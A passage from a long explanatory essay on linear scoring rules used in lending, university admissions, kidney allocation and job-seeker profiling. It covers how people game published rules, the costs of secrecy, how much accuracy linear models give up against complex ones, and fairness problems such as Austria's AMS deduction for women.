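| Hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23%. Switching from a hidden ordinary rule to a disclosed robust one would increase a lender's error by only 9.3%. When both rules were hidden, the difference between them was too small to be conclusive.

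The study shows that publishing a linear rule can do limited damage if the designer allows for gaming. But the rules predicted poorly even without gaming, with errors about as large as the average payment. In the data from people's first week with the app, phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. For the income rules alone, the robust version's advantage could easily be due to chance. Some of the other characteristics, such as how many texts a person had sent in an earlier week, would interest a lender much less. A real loan may also be worth far more than $10, which would give people a stronger reason to game the rule.

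Rules that resist gaming can also be harder to understand, because complex behaviours, such as how much the number of texts varied from day to day, were harder to manipulate than simple counts.

Few institutions could run an experiment like this before choosing their weights, so Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour. Estimates of how hard each behaviour was to change, based on these guesses, had a correlation of only 0.30 with the estimates from the experiment. Even so, in simulations, a rule based on the guesses predicted income much better than the ordinary rule did, and predicted intelligence about as well.

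### What secrecy costs

Many companies keep their rules secret and refit them periodically as people's behaviour changes. Björkegren and colleagues simulated refitting in an example they chose to show how badly it can fail. The ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on the original data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Refitting reduced the error to about 1,500, but the next refit raised it back to 4,200, because each refit used people's behaviour under the previous rule and they then adapted to the new one. The robust rule had an error of 7. In a milder simulation based on the Kenyan data, refitting did nearly as well as the robust method after about four rounds, then got worse.

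Keeping the rule secret reduced gaming in the experiment. When people could see the rule, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39% when they couldn't. But each person had only a week to respond to each offer. Björkegren and colleagues mention a fraudster who spent months studying a lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day.

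Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from decisions. Linear rules are especially easy to work out. Four students who know their totals and have sufficiently different records can together calculate the bursary formula's three weights and any constant. If they know only who won, they need many more cases. Before SCHUFA published its scorecard, the OpenSCHUFA campaign collected people's data to reconstruct the secret formula.

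Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study what happens when people have to guess the rule from other people's results. They define the price of opacity as

error when people respond to their guess − error when they respond to the true rule.

If it is positive, the institution would make fewer mistakes by publishing its rule. This can happen even if the guesses are nearly right. Suppose the college again wants students with at least 40 genuine points, expects everyone to fake up to 4, and sets the threshold at 44. It keeps this secret, and the students guess 42:

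| Genuine points | If the college publishes 44 | If students guess 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 to under 40 | Cannot reach 44, refused | Raise their score to 42, refused |
| 40 to under 42 | Raise their score to 44, accepted | Raise their score to 42, refused |
| 42 to under 44 | Raise their score to 44, accepted | Do nothing, refused |
| 44 or more | Accepted | Accepted |

The guess is wrong only about totals between 42 and 44, but everyone with between 40 and 44 genuine points loses a bursary they should have had. Ghalme and colleagues call these people the enlargement set. The college also made a mistake when it chose 44, because it assumed students would know the threshold.

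The price of opacity can also be negative, meaning that secrecy reduces errors. If the college sets the threshold at 40 with no allowance for gaming, and the students guess 38, those who fake their way to 38 fail and only those with 40 genuine points win, so secrecy prevents every mistake. Secrecy also reduced errors in Kenya, where the robust rule had an error of $3.71 when hidden and $4.13 when disclosed. The participants probably had too little time and too few examples to learn the rules for themselves.

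Recent work also suggests that the effect of publishing a rule depends on the setting. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) shows that hiding a rule can backfire when an institution keeps learning as new people arrive, according to *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026). The latter simulates ride-hailing drivers with language models and finds that the effect of disclosure depends on how the company assigns rides. It also cites earlier work in which publishing an algorithm often helped the company but not necessarily the people being judged. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) models an institution that may be vague about its rule within limits set by a regulator, and examines when the institution would choose to be open out of self-interest.

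Secrecy affects some applicants more than others. In Ghalme and colleagues' experiments on a large set of loan requests, it could disproportionately harm people with few social connections, who had fewer examples from which to guess the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work in which people learn only from others like themselves, and some groups get worse results because they know less about the rule. A student who is the first in the family to apply for the bursary may not know that attendance counts, which another student may have learned from older friends who won it. Publishing the formula gives both students the same information, although one of them may still find it easier to game.

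## How much accuracy a linear rule gives up

Gaming makes a rule less accurate after an institution publishes it. A linear rule may also predict worse from the start, because a weighted sum cannot express every pattern that a boosted model or a neural network can. For yes-or-no outcomes such as graduating or defaulting, recent studies found losses from almost nothing to about seven points of AUC. Rudin's view that interpretable models can usually predict about as well as black boxes fits the Danish admissions data well but the credit data less well, at least if the interpretable model must be linear.

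### Danish university admissions

Nielsen and colleagues trained models to predict which students would complete their degree, using data on about 377,000 students who entered Danish higher education between 2006 and 2016. They tested the models on 47,000 students who entered in 2017. The table shows each AUC as the number of graduate-dropout pairs, out of 1,000, that the model ranked correctly, so 68.5% appears as 685.

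| Information | Model | Correct pairs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade average and programme | Logistic regression | 644 |
| Grade average and programme | Gradient boosting | 646 |
| Detailed grades and programme | LSTM (an older neural network for sequences) | 674 |
| Detailed grades and programme | Logistic regression | 685 |
| Detailed grades and programme | Gradient boosting | 685 |
| Detailed grades and programme | Transformer | 696 |

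Detailed grades improved logistic regression by 41 pairs, and replacing logistic regression with a transformer gained another 11. Gradient boosting gained nothing in the main test, although it averaged about 3 pairs more than logistic regression over several training runs.

Some of the transformer's 11-pair advantage may also come from better information. Its input was each transcript as a series of separate grades, with course level and exam type, while logistic regression mostly got averages. Adding data on students' applications, sex, origin and parents' income to the logistic regression raised it to 694 pairs, nearly as many as the transformer got from grades alone. Danish universities may not select on the personal attributes, but the result suggests that extra information can improve accuracy as much as a more complex model can.

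Denmark recently decided to cut its university intake by about 10%. Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a cut by removing the lowest-ranked tenth of students in each programme, 4,025 in total. They then counted how many of these students had graduated, since a better ranking would remove fewer graduates.

| Ranking | Future graduates turned away | Improvement on current ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Current (grade average or human assessment) | 2,281 | – |
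| Logistic regression | 1,904 | 377 |
| Gradient boosting | 1,890 | 391 |
| LSTM | 1,863 | 418 |
| Transformer | 1,768 | 513 |

The LSTM did better than logistic regression here despite its lower AUC. AUC is based on pairs from the whole ranking and across all programmes, whereas the cut affects only the bottom tenth of each programme. A university comparing models should therefore test them at the cut-off it plans to use. If it cut more than about 20% of places, the differences between the models and the current ranking would also be less clear.

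The simulation doesn't require guessing what the rejected students would have done, because they had all actually enrolled. For the same reason, it can't show how well the models would rank applicants the universities had refused.

The researchers estimate that each additional graduate brings the Danish state about $230,000 in taxes. Logistic regression would add 377 graduates from each year's intake, worth $86 million. They estimate that the system would cost $1 million to set up and $16.6 million a year to run. Most of the running cost, $15.6 million, is the value of graduates lost when officials override the ranking. This figure assumes that officials would override 18% of decisions, a rate from a study of judges setting bail, and the researchers call it very uncertain.

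The $86 million is also uncertain. It may be too high, because it is based on comparing a degree with no higher education, and a student turned away from one programme might well graduate from another. But the researchers also used the lowest available estimate of a degree's value and a low tax rate, both of which reduce the figure.

Nielsen and colleagues say the improvement would come with less human oversight and transparency. Danish applicants can now compare their grade average with last year's threshold. Under any of the new models, they would find it harder to tell which programmes they could get into. Officials could still overrule the model, but moving one applicant up the list moves others down. Nielsen and colleagues think logistic regression could nevertheless meet regulators' demands, because its weights are visible. They are unsure about the transformer, because methods for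 explaining it give inconsistent results.

Their logistic regression is also much longer than a short scorecard. It probably has hundreds of weights, covering average grades in individual courses, study lines and places of study, so few applicants could work out their own score.

### Loan defaults

Linear rules do worse in credit scoring. Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, compared 33 methods of predicting default on 14 sets of loan records. Logistic regression came 27th:

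| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (tabular foundation model) | 76.4% |
| CatBoost (gradient boosting) | 75.0% |
| Random forest | 73.9% |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 72.5% |
| Logistic regression | 71.5% |

TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 data sets, correctly ranking about 50 more pairs per 1,000 on average. The researchers tuned the boosted models separately for each data set but did not tune TabPFN-3.

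*TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the model, which Prior Labs trained entirely on artificial tables. To score a new applicant, the network compares that person with the past borrowers in the lender's table and averages the borrowers' outcomes, counting those it treats as most similar more heavily. The lender has no list of weights to publish because the result depends on other customers' records and on 53 million fixed numbers inside the network.

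Part of the five-point gap may come from how the researchers set up the logistic regression. They standardised numerical features but apparently did not divide them into bands, so the score could only rise steadily or fall steadily as a feature increased. A scorecard like SCHUFA's gives each band its own points, so it can follow a curve, for example if both very new and very old accounts are risky. In Selbæk and Hammer's tests, fitting one curve per feature closed half of the gap between a linear model and the black boxes. The credit benchmark had no such model, so it is unknown how much accuracy a well-built scorecard would lose on these data.

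Baesens and colleagues also removed defaults from six of the data sets step by step, to imitate lenders whose customers rarely default. They used every method with its standard settings:

| Share of borrowers who default | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 71.6% | 77.0% | 78.3% |
| 0.25% | 68.9% | 68.3% | 71.8% |

TabPFN-3's lead over logistic regression shrank from 6.7 points to 2.9, and CatBoost fell slightly behind. At a default rate of 0.25%, a file of 30,000 borrowers contains only 75 defaults, too few for a boosted model to learn much about combinations of features. Logistic regression has less to learn, so its performance drops less when defaults are scarce.

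Small samples had a similar effect on CatBoost. With records of only 750 borrowers, it reached 67.7% and logistic regression 67.3%. TabPFN-3 still reached 70.0%, probably because it had already learned from many other tables. This weakens what used to be a good statistical reason for a small lender to prefer a simple model.

Logistic regression predicted the overall default rate most accurately. On average across the data sets, its prediction was 0.08 percentage points too low. TabPFN-3's prediction was too low every time, by an average of 1.42 points, while CatBoost's was 1.27 points too high on average. With errors of this size, a lender with 100,000 loans would see 80 more defaults than logistic regression predicted, or 1,420 more than TabPFN-3 predicted.

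Logistic regression has this advantage because its fitted constant makes the predicted number of defaults in the training data equal the actual number, unless the designer also penalises the constant. But a model can get the total right and still be wrong about individuals, and TabPFN-3's probabilities were more accurate overall when the researchers scored them borrower by borrower. A lender can also correct a wrong average prediction afterwards without changing the ranking of applicants.

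### Donated kidneys

A 2026 study of kidney donation also estimates how much is lost by requiring a rule to be interpretable, though not by requiring it to be linear. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States never reach a patient, often because they deteriorate while one transplant centre after another declines them. Coordinators can save time by offering a kidney to patients lower on the list, but this disadvantages the patients they skip.

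Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, predicted whether a kidney would find a taker among the first 100 patients on the list. A hard-to-place kidney left in the normal queue counted as a cost of 1, and an easy-to-place kidney taken out of the queue as 0.5. These are the average costs over 21,574 kidneys:

| Method | Average cost per kidney |
|---|---|
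| XGBoost | 0.131 |
| Interpretable rules, with XGBoost for unclear cases | 0.143 |
| Single decision tree | 0.151 |
| Logistic regression with five features | 0.165 |

The interpretable rules cost 9.1% more than XGBoost. They are if-then rules taken from decision trees, such as one for kidneys with a poor quality score, scarring above 20% and damaged blood vessels. They covered 93.5% of cases, and XGBoost handled the rest. About two thirds of the extra cost came from the 14% of kidneys for which only one of the two sets of rules gave a confident answer. For the 79% of kidneys on which both sets agreed, the rules cost about 5% more than XGBoost.

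The only linear model in the table, a logistic regression, had a 26% higher cost than XGBoost, but the comparison is unfair because XGBoost had more information. The logistic regression used the donor's age, history of diabetes, creatinine level, a quality score and whether a child was involved. XGBoost could use features built from 188 inputs, including biopsy results. The study does not show how much of the 26% gap would remain if the logistic regression also had the biopsy results.

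### Interpretable models compared with one another

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. It included no black-box models, so its results show only how linear models compare with other interpretable models.

The linear models were among the worst at predicting a number. The best were symbolic regression, which searches for a short mathematical formula, and explainable boosting machines, which mainly add up one curve per feature. For yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines were slightly ahead, and most other methods, including logistic regression, performed about equally well.

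This favours linear selection rules, since most of them predict a yes-or-no outcome. Such a rule only has to put people on the right side of a cut-off, so it can fit a curved relationship poorly and still make few mistakes. However, the researchers also tried to predict which method would work best on a data set from features such as its size and how strongly the two classes overlapped. They succeeded for numerical outcomes but not for yes-or-no outcomes, so an institution has to try several methods on its own records to find the best one.

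### Earlier tests on arrests and family life

Two older comparisons did much to spread the idea that complex models add little. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid used the Broward County records that ProPublica published. COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years in 65.4% of cases. A logistic regression using only age and the number of previous convictions was right in 66.8%. Predicting that nobody would be arrested again would have been right in about 55%.

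COMPAS may itself be linear, so its result mainly suggests that a long questionnaire added nothing to two basic facts. Dressel and Farid also tried a support vector machine, which can model curves and interactions. With seven features, it was right in 65.2% of cases, so the added complexity did not help either. The three CORELS conditions that matched COMPAS are if-then rules rather than a weighted sum.

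In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams predicted six outcomes for American families with a 15-year-old child, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Salganik and colleagues (2020) report the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The teams had nearly 13,000 features on about 4,200 families, collected since the child's birth. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. Simple regressions with four features chosen by an expert did almost as well.

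Later work has partly weakened this conclusion. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on the health, work and income records of millions of Danes. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years more accurately than logistic regression did. Detailed histories of millions of people can evidently reveal patterns that a survey of a few thousand families cannot. TabPFN-3's results on small credit samples also suggest that complex models may be more accurate even on small data sets.

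But these methods have not made people's lives predictable in general. Nielsen and colleagues also used a transformer on Danish records and gained only 1.1 points. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from the Fragile Families study for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They conclude that researchers should expect many life outcomes to remain unpredictable, even with complex algorithms and large data sets.

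### Why the difference is often small

Chance limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose the college knew each student's exact probability of finishing, and it was 60% for half the students and 40% for the rest. Ranking students by these probabilities would give an AUC of only 60%, because many students with the better chance drop out and many with the worse chance finish. A useful linear rule would score between 50% and 60%, so even a perfect model could not do much better. If the probabilities were 95% and 5%, the exact ranking would give an AUC of 95%, which leaves much more room for models to differ.

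Nobody knows how accurate predictions about Danish students could be. An AUC of about 70% could mean that chance matters a great deal, or that the records lack something important, such as motivation. In the second case, a complex model would not help much either until someone recorded the missing information.

Chance also makes complicated patterns hard to learn. Among thousands of possible combinations of features, some will seem to predict graduation in one year's records by luck. A flexible model can fit these combinations and then do worse on the next year's students. A linear rule is less likely to fit chance patterns because it considers far fewer patterns.

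Rudin expects a large Rashomon set to contain a simple model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn this idea into a theory. A model f belongs to the Rashomon set if

L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ,

where L is the average error on the training data, "best" is the model with the lowest error, and θ is the extra error that someone is willing to accept. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all the models under consideration that belong to the set.

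A rough calculation shows why a high ratio helps. Suppose one model in 100 is good enough and 500 of the models are simple. If those 500 were a random sample of all the models, the chance that at least one was good enough would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. If only one model in a million were good enough, that chance would be about 0.05%.

Linear rules are not a random sample, however, because they all miss the same kinds of pattern. To prove that an accurate simpler model exists, Semenova and colleagues must therefore also assume that the simpler class of models can approximate the larger class closely enough. Roughly, this means that some simple model gives almost the same predictions as a good complex one. Its error is then almost as low, so it belongs to the set too. If the outcome depends on strong interactions, there may be no linear rule that comes close to the good complex models,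 in which case the theorem does not apply.

The size of the set also depends on θ. A bank willing to give up five points of AUC will find simple models on almost any credit data set, but it may find none if it will give up only half a point. The theory cannot determine how much accuracy a bank should give up.

Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard methods first, which is quick, and looking for a simple model if the results are similar. In their experiments, when the Rashomon set was large, most standard methods performed about equally well and accurate simple models existed. In the Danish study, the four methods were within 2.2 points of each other when they used detailed grades, so it would be worth looking for a much shorter scorecard there. In the credit benchmark, many complex methods performed about equally well, but logistic regression trailed them. A simple model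 that matches them may still exist, but it may need curves or a few interactions.

### Where linear rules lose a lot

A linear rule can reproduce some interactions. In the earlier example, the college's black box funded only students with both good grades and good attendance. Giving one point for each and requiring two points selects the same students.

Linear rules fail badly when a feature helps some people and harms others. Suppose evening classes suit students with jobs and daytime classes suit everyone else. Students whose timetable suits them have an 80% chance of finishing, and the others have 40%:

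| | Evening classes | Daytime classes |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job | 80% | 40% |
| No job | 40% | 80% |

If the four groups are equally large, no weights on "has a job" and "takes evening classes" can give an AUC above 50%. A model that uses the interaction between the two features reaches 71%. The college could also get 71% from a linear rule by adding a feature for "timetable suits the student", but someone has to think of that feature, whereas a boosted model can find the pattern without help.

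Such failures reduce accuracy most when chance has little effect on the outcome, as with the chess positions in the tests by Jung and colleagues. A flexible model with enough examples can then come close to 100% accuracy, while the linear rule stays far behind however much data it gets.

Linear rules also suit text and images poorly, for similar reasons. A brighter pixel in one corner of a photograph does not make the photograph more likely to show a dog, because what the pixel indicates depends on the other pixels. The word "late" in a loan officer's notes may be part of "paid late" or "never late". Baesens and colleagues note that deep learning has done well in credit risk with text, networks of connected borrowers and records that change over time.

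Linear models also do much worse at predicting amounts. Baesens and colleagues tested how well various methods predict the share of a loan that a lender loses after a default. Linear regression explained 34% of the variation, CatBoost 49% and TabPFN-3 54%. These losses tend to cluster near zero and near the full amount, which a weighted sum handles badly. Lenders use such estimates mainly for pricing and reserves. But a bank that chose borrowers by expected profit instead of default risk would also need them for selection, and a linear rule could then lose much more accuracy than the AUC figures suggest.

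### When a small difference matters

A difference of one point of AUC can be worth a lot to an institution that makes many decisions. In the Danish simulation, the transformer turned away 136 fewer future graduates than logistic regression while cutting the same 4,025 places. At $230,000 per graduate, that comes to

136 × $230,000 ≈ $31 million

for each year's intake. Nielsen and colleagues think this could pay for a large increase in the cost of running and regulating the system.

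A single programme that cuts 10 of its 100 places would gain much less. It would keep about

10 × 136 / 4,025 ≈ 0.34

more future graduates a year, or one every three years. For that programme, a formula that applicants can read is probably worth more than the transformer's extra accuracy. A ministry that ranks the whole country's students has a harder choice, because the formula would cost 136 students a year a degree they would have completed.

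## Fairness between groups

If Denmark used a simple formula, it would turn away more people who would have graduated, and they might come mostly from certain groups. Supporters of linear rules often argue that visible weights make such differences easier to find and challenge. Critics answer that a rule simple enough to read may be too crude to treat different groups well.

### Austria's deduction for women

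In October 2018 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced that it would score job seekers to help decide how much support to offer them. Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter (2018), in *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell*, described the method and printed one of its formulas. It is a logistic regression that predicts whether someone will have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months. These are some of the weights:

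| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Constant | +0.10 |
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Care duties (counted only for women) | −0.15 |
| Aged 30–49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 |

The constant alone gives a chance of 52%, which applies to an Austrian man under 30 who has only compulsory schooling, has worked steadily in services and lives in a region with plenty of jobs. An otherwise identical woman has a 49% chance, or 45% if she has care duties, which do not lower a man's chance. At 50, a woman with care duties has a 29% chance.

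The AMS planned to give less support to people with a chance of employment above 66%, because they would probably find work anyway. It also planned to spend less on people with a chance below 25% of working at least 180 days in two years, and to refer them to an outside organisation. The middle group would get most of the training. A deduction could therefore help someone near the upper cut-off. A young man from another EU country with an apprenticeship and a background in production has a 67% chance, which puts him in the top group. A woman with the same profile has a 64% chance and stays in the middle group. Near the lower cut-off, a similar deduction would reduce the support a woman receives.

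Critics soon objected to the deductions. Kayser-Bril (2019), in *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, called the system very likely illegal. According to *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020), the AMS replied that it was describing the "harsh reality" of the labour market. Its president defended the women-only deduction for care duties by saying that such duties had hardly affected men's job prospects. Digital Watch's *Discriminatory employment algorithm towards women and disabled* adds that the head of the AMS cited a commitment to spend half of its resources on women and said that few women were in the lowest group.

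The weights may well have described the labour market correctly, but that does not settle whether an agency should give someone less help because employers discriminate against people like them. Giving them less help could also make the predictions come true. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* warns that people who get less support may find fewer jobs, and that the agency would then use those results to update its model.

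French claimants could not have such an argument about their benefits score until campaigners obtained the code. But the Austrian public saw only part of the system. The AMS model had 96 versions, one for each combination of two definitions of success, four groups of job seekers and twelve points in time. The AMS said in a reply published by the digital rights group epicenter.works that it had published all the criteria. According to Digital Watch, it had released only two of the versions.

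The published regression was apparently a simplification of the system. Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) report in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* that the AMS actually sorted job seekers into groups with similar records, using a procedure it never fully disclosed. Critics were therefore examining an approximation, the problem Rudin warns about with black boxes.

### The court case

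Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, before its planned nationwide launch, because it found no sufficient legal basis for the profiling. The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban that December. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's highest administrative court, then ordered a new review. On 1 September 2025 the lower court ruled for the AMS again, because its advisers could override the score. Only an extraordinary appeal remained possible (Eurofound, *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR*, 2025).

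By then the AMS had deleted all the work it had developed for the project, worth about €2.5 million. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the AMS will not revive the system, and that its head said one would probably use AI today instead of regression. The dispute was about data protection and automated decisions, so the ruling did not settle whether the deduction for women was discriminatory. A more complex successor might treat women no better, and critics would have no single weight to point to.

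### What the deduction did not reveal

Achterhold and colleagues reconstructed the version for young adults and applied it to records of 678 job seekers under 25 in Vienna, holding back 30% for testing. In the test data, women found work more often than men, and the model exaggerated this difference. Judging by its results, it put roughly 21% of the women but only 2% of the men in the high-chance group.

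Among people who did not find work, the share wrongly placed in the high-chance group was 19 percentage points higher for women than for men. The AMS would have offered the women misplaced in this way less support, although they needed it.

Someone who had seen only the −0.14 in the main formula would probably have expected the opposite mistake. But the version for young adults has its own weights, and the women may also have scored better on other features. The test covered only about 200 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result shows why critics need outcomes as well as weights. From a visible deduction, they can see how the rule treats two people who are otherwise identical, but men and women in the records usually differ in other ways too.

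### When a feature means different things

A formula can treat a group badly even if it does not deduct points for belonging to that group. Suppose that most bursary applicants who miss classes have lost interest, but those who look after a relative miss them because they are needed at home. The college gives 2 points for each attendance decile, which is right for most students. Carers in the top decile are as likely to finish as other students in that decile, but each decile should count for only half a point for carers, so the formula underrates carers with lower attendance.

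The table shows three carers with a grade average of 9 and no failed courses. The last column gives the score of a non-carer who is equally likely to finish:

| Attendance decile | Points under the formula | Points that match the carer's chances |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47 | 47 |
| 6 | 39 | 45 |
| 2 | 31 | 43 |

With a threshold of 40, the college refuses the second and third carers, although both should get places. Nobody reading the formula would notice, because it gives everyone the same 2 points per decile. If one student in ten were a carer, refitting the weights would hardly help, because the other nine would mostly determine them. A boosted model could learn a separate pattern for carers if the college had recorded who they were and had data on enough of them.

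### Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that simple rules have a more general problem. Their model has an advantaged group, A, and a disadvantaged group, D. An applicant's true quality, such as their chance of finishing a course, depends on their features but not on their group.

A simple rule, in their sense, sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes some features, such as "good grades", and leaves others open, such as the quality of the essay. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's average quality as their score, and at least one cell must contain people of different quality. Short decision trees and rules that drop a feature both work this way.

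The theorem also needs an assumption about disadvantage. If applicants with features x are better than applicants with features x′, then

μ(x, A) / μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A) / μ(x′, D),

where μ(x, A) is the share of all applicants who have features x and belong to group A. In other words, the better the record, the more the advantaged group outnumbers the disadvantaged one. A lower average in the disadvantaged group is not enough. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case where that group has the lower average but does better among people with the same value of the main feature, and there the theorem fails.

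Their own example is a college that stops using admission essays. With some invented numbers, suppose that 100 applicants have good grades:

| Group | Strong essay, 90% chance of finishing | Weak essay, 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 60 | 20 |
| Disadvantaged | 10 | 10 |

The college has ten places and draws lots between applicants it ranks equally. These are the expected results of four ways to rank the 100:

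| Ranking | Average chance of finishing | Places for the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 81% | 20% |
| Disadvantaged applicants with strong essays first | 90% | 100% |
| Grades and group | 82.5% | 0% |
| Grades and essays | 90% | 14% |

The theorem's first conclusion is that, for any simple rule, some more complex rule does at least as well on both average quality and the disadvantaged group's share, however many places there are, and strictly better on both for some number of places. Here, putting disadvantaged applicants with strong essays first improves on using grades alone in this way.

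The second conclusion is that a simple rule creates a reason to discriminate. Knowing an applicant's group adds nothing if the college reads the essays, but if it doesn't, group membership helps predict how good the essay would have been. A college that cares only about results would then favor the advantaged group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to a field experiment by Agan and Starr, which found that racial gaps in callbacks grew when American jurisdictions barred employers from asking applicants about criminal records.

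The last row of the table limits how far this result supports critics of simple rules. Ranking by grades and essays is as accurate as possible, but it gives the disadvantaged group fewer places than ranking by grades alone. The rule that does better than grades alone on both accuracy and places for the disadvantaged group prefers disadvantaged applicants to equally good advantaged ones. A college that switched from a simple rule to an accurate black box could therefore admit fewer disadvantaged students.

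Kleinberg and Mullainathan say that linear approximation is not simplification in their sense, and leave open whether their results extend to it. A long formula with decimal weights can give almost everyone a different score, so it need not put different people in the same cell. The results are more likely to apply to short scorecards. The college's three-question scorecard has only seven possible totals, so it treats many different students alike. A more general version of the theorem covers any rule that ignores group membership, sorts people into cells and ranks the cells by average quality. A scorecard seems to fit that description if people with higher totals do better on average.

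### Restricting lenders or auditing them

A regulator concerned about gaps between groups could require simple models, or allow complex ones and check them. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares these policies in a model where a lender wants accurate predictions and a regulator also wants similar average scores for minority and majority borrowers.

The regulator can't read the lender's complex model, but can summarise it by running a linear regression of its scores on a few features. The regulator then sets the weights this regression must produce, and the lender may use any model that produces them. In one example from credit data, the share of a person's accounts that had ever been overdue had a weight of 0.256 in the summary of the lender's preferred model, and the regulator required 0.143. With the lower weight, a share ten percentage points higher raised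 the predicted risk of default by 1.1 percentage points less.

An "agnostic" audit uses the features that best predict repayment, while a "targeted" audit uses those that best predict who belongs to the minority, because that is where the lender and the regulator disagree.

Let f be the lender's preferred score and f* the regulator's. Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator does better with an audit than with a simple model if

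error in predicting f − f* from a few features < error in predicting f* from a few features.

A few features may be enough to describe the disagreement between lender and regulator, even if they are far too few to predict who will repay. In that case, the regulator should allow the complex model and audit it. A simple model is better if the disagreement is large and hard to describe.

They tested this on about 300,000 credit files of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model used boosting and 518 features, and the simple model was a linear regression with five. Neither used minority status, which the researchers inferred from names and addresses. The lender approved everyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 85%.

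| Lender's model | Approval gap in favour of the majority | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no audit | 4.5 points | 0.093 |
| Simple linear | 1.8 points | 0.110 |
| Complex, agnostic audit | 0.9 points | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted audit | About 0 | 0.103 |

The linear model had a much smaller gap than the unaudited black box, which supports the view that simple rules are fairer. But both audited models had smaller gaps than the linear model and predicted better. Even with linear weights chosen to suit the regulator, a gap of 1.0 points remained.

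A model limited to five of 518 features is an extreme case of a simple model. A scorecard like SCHUFA's, with twelve criteria divided into bands, would probably have predicted better. Equal approval rates also do not show whether the lender makes as many mistakes about one group as about another. The audit helps only the regulator. A refused borrower still cannot check the decision, so an audit can replace a readable formula as a protection for groups but not for individuals.

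### Other comparisons of simple and complex models

Two older studies, which Achterhold and colleagues summarise, also compared ways to predict long-term unemployment. In Flanders, Desiere and Struyven found that an algorithm was more accurate than a simple rule but had a larger gap between groups in wrong high-risk predictions. In Germany, Kern and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy differed considerably in how they treated women and foreigners. An institution choosing between these models could have picked a fairer one with little loss of accuracy.

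In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) tried logistic regression, decision trees, random forests and boosting on four tasks, including choosing people for mental health support in Kansas and finding pupils at risk of dropping out in El Salvador. They measured the share of people in need that each programme would reach. Every type of model left large gaps in this share between groups. In Kansas, the share was about 50% higher for white people than for others.

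The Viennese records, which date from 2014, also give reason for caution about linear models. Achterhold and colleagues fitted a new logistic regression to them, which was slightly more accurate than the Austrian formula, at 69% against 67%. But the gap between the shares of women and men put in the high-chance group rose from 19 to 30 percentage points. Because both models are linear, this comparison cannot show whether a black box would have done better, but it does show that a linear form does little to guarantee fairness between groups.

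### Extra lines and separate thresholds

A designer who knows that a feature means something different for one group can build that difference into a linear rule. The college could add two lines for carers, one that adds 15 points and one that deducts 1.5 points per attendance decile. The carer in the sixth decile would then get 27 + 12 + 15 − 9 = 45 points, the score that the student's chances justify.

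The new rule is still a weighted sum, but carers may well think that the second line penalises them for going to class. To let every feature count differently for carers, the college would in effect need a second formula. The Austrian system counted care duties only for women and had separate versions for young people, migrants and people with interrupted careers, which helps explain how it reached 96 models.

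Alternatively, the college could keep one formula and lower the threshold for carers, say to 34 points. This is easy to explain, and the carer with 39 points would win. The carer with 31 points would still lose despite having good enough chances. A carer in the top attendance decile with a grade average of 5 would win with 35 points, although that score correctly reflects the student's chances. A non-carer with the same record would lose.

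Despite such individual errors, separate thresholds can greatly reduce differences in results between groups. Rodolfa and colleagues used them to remove most of the gaps in their four tasks, while the share of selected people who belonged on the list changed by no more than one percentage point. In Vienna, separate thresholds for women and men nearly closed the gaps in error rates but lowered the Austrian formula's accuracy from 67% to 64%.

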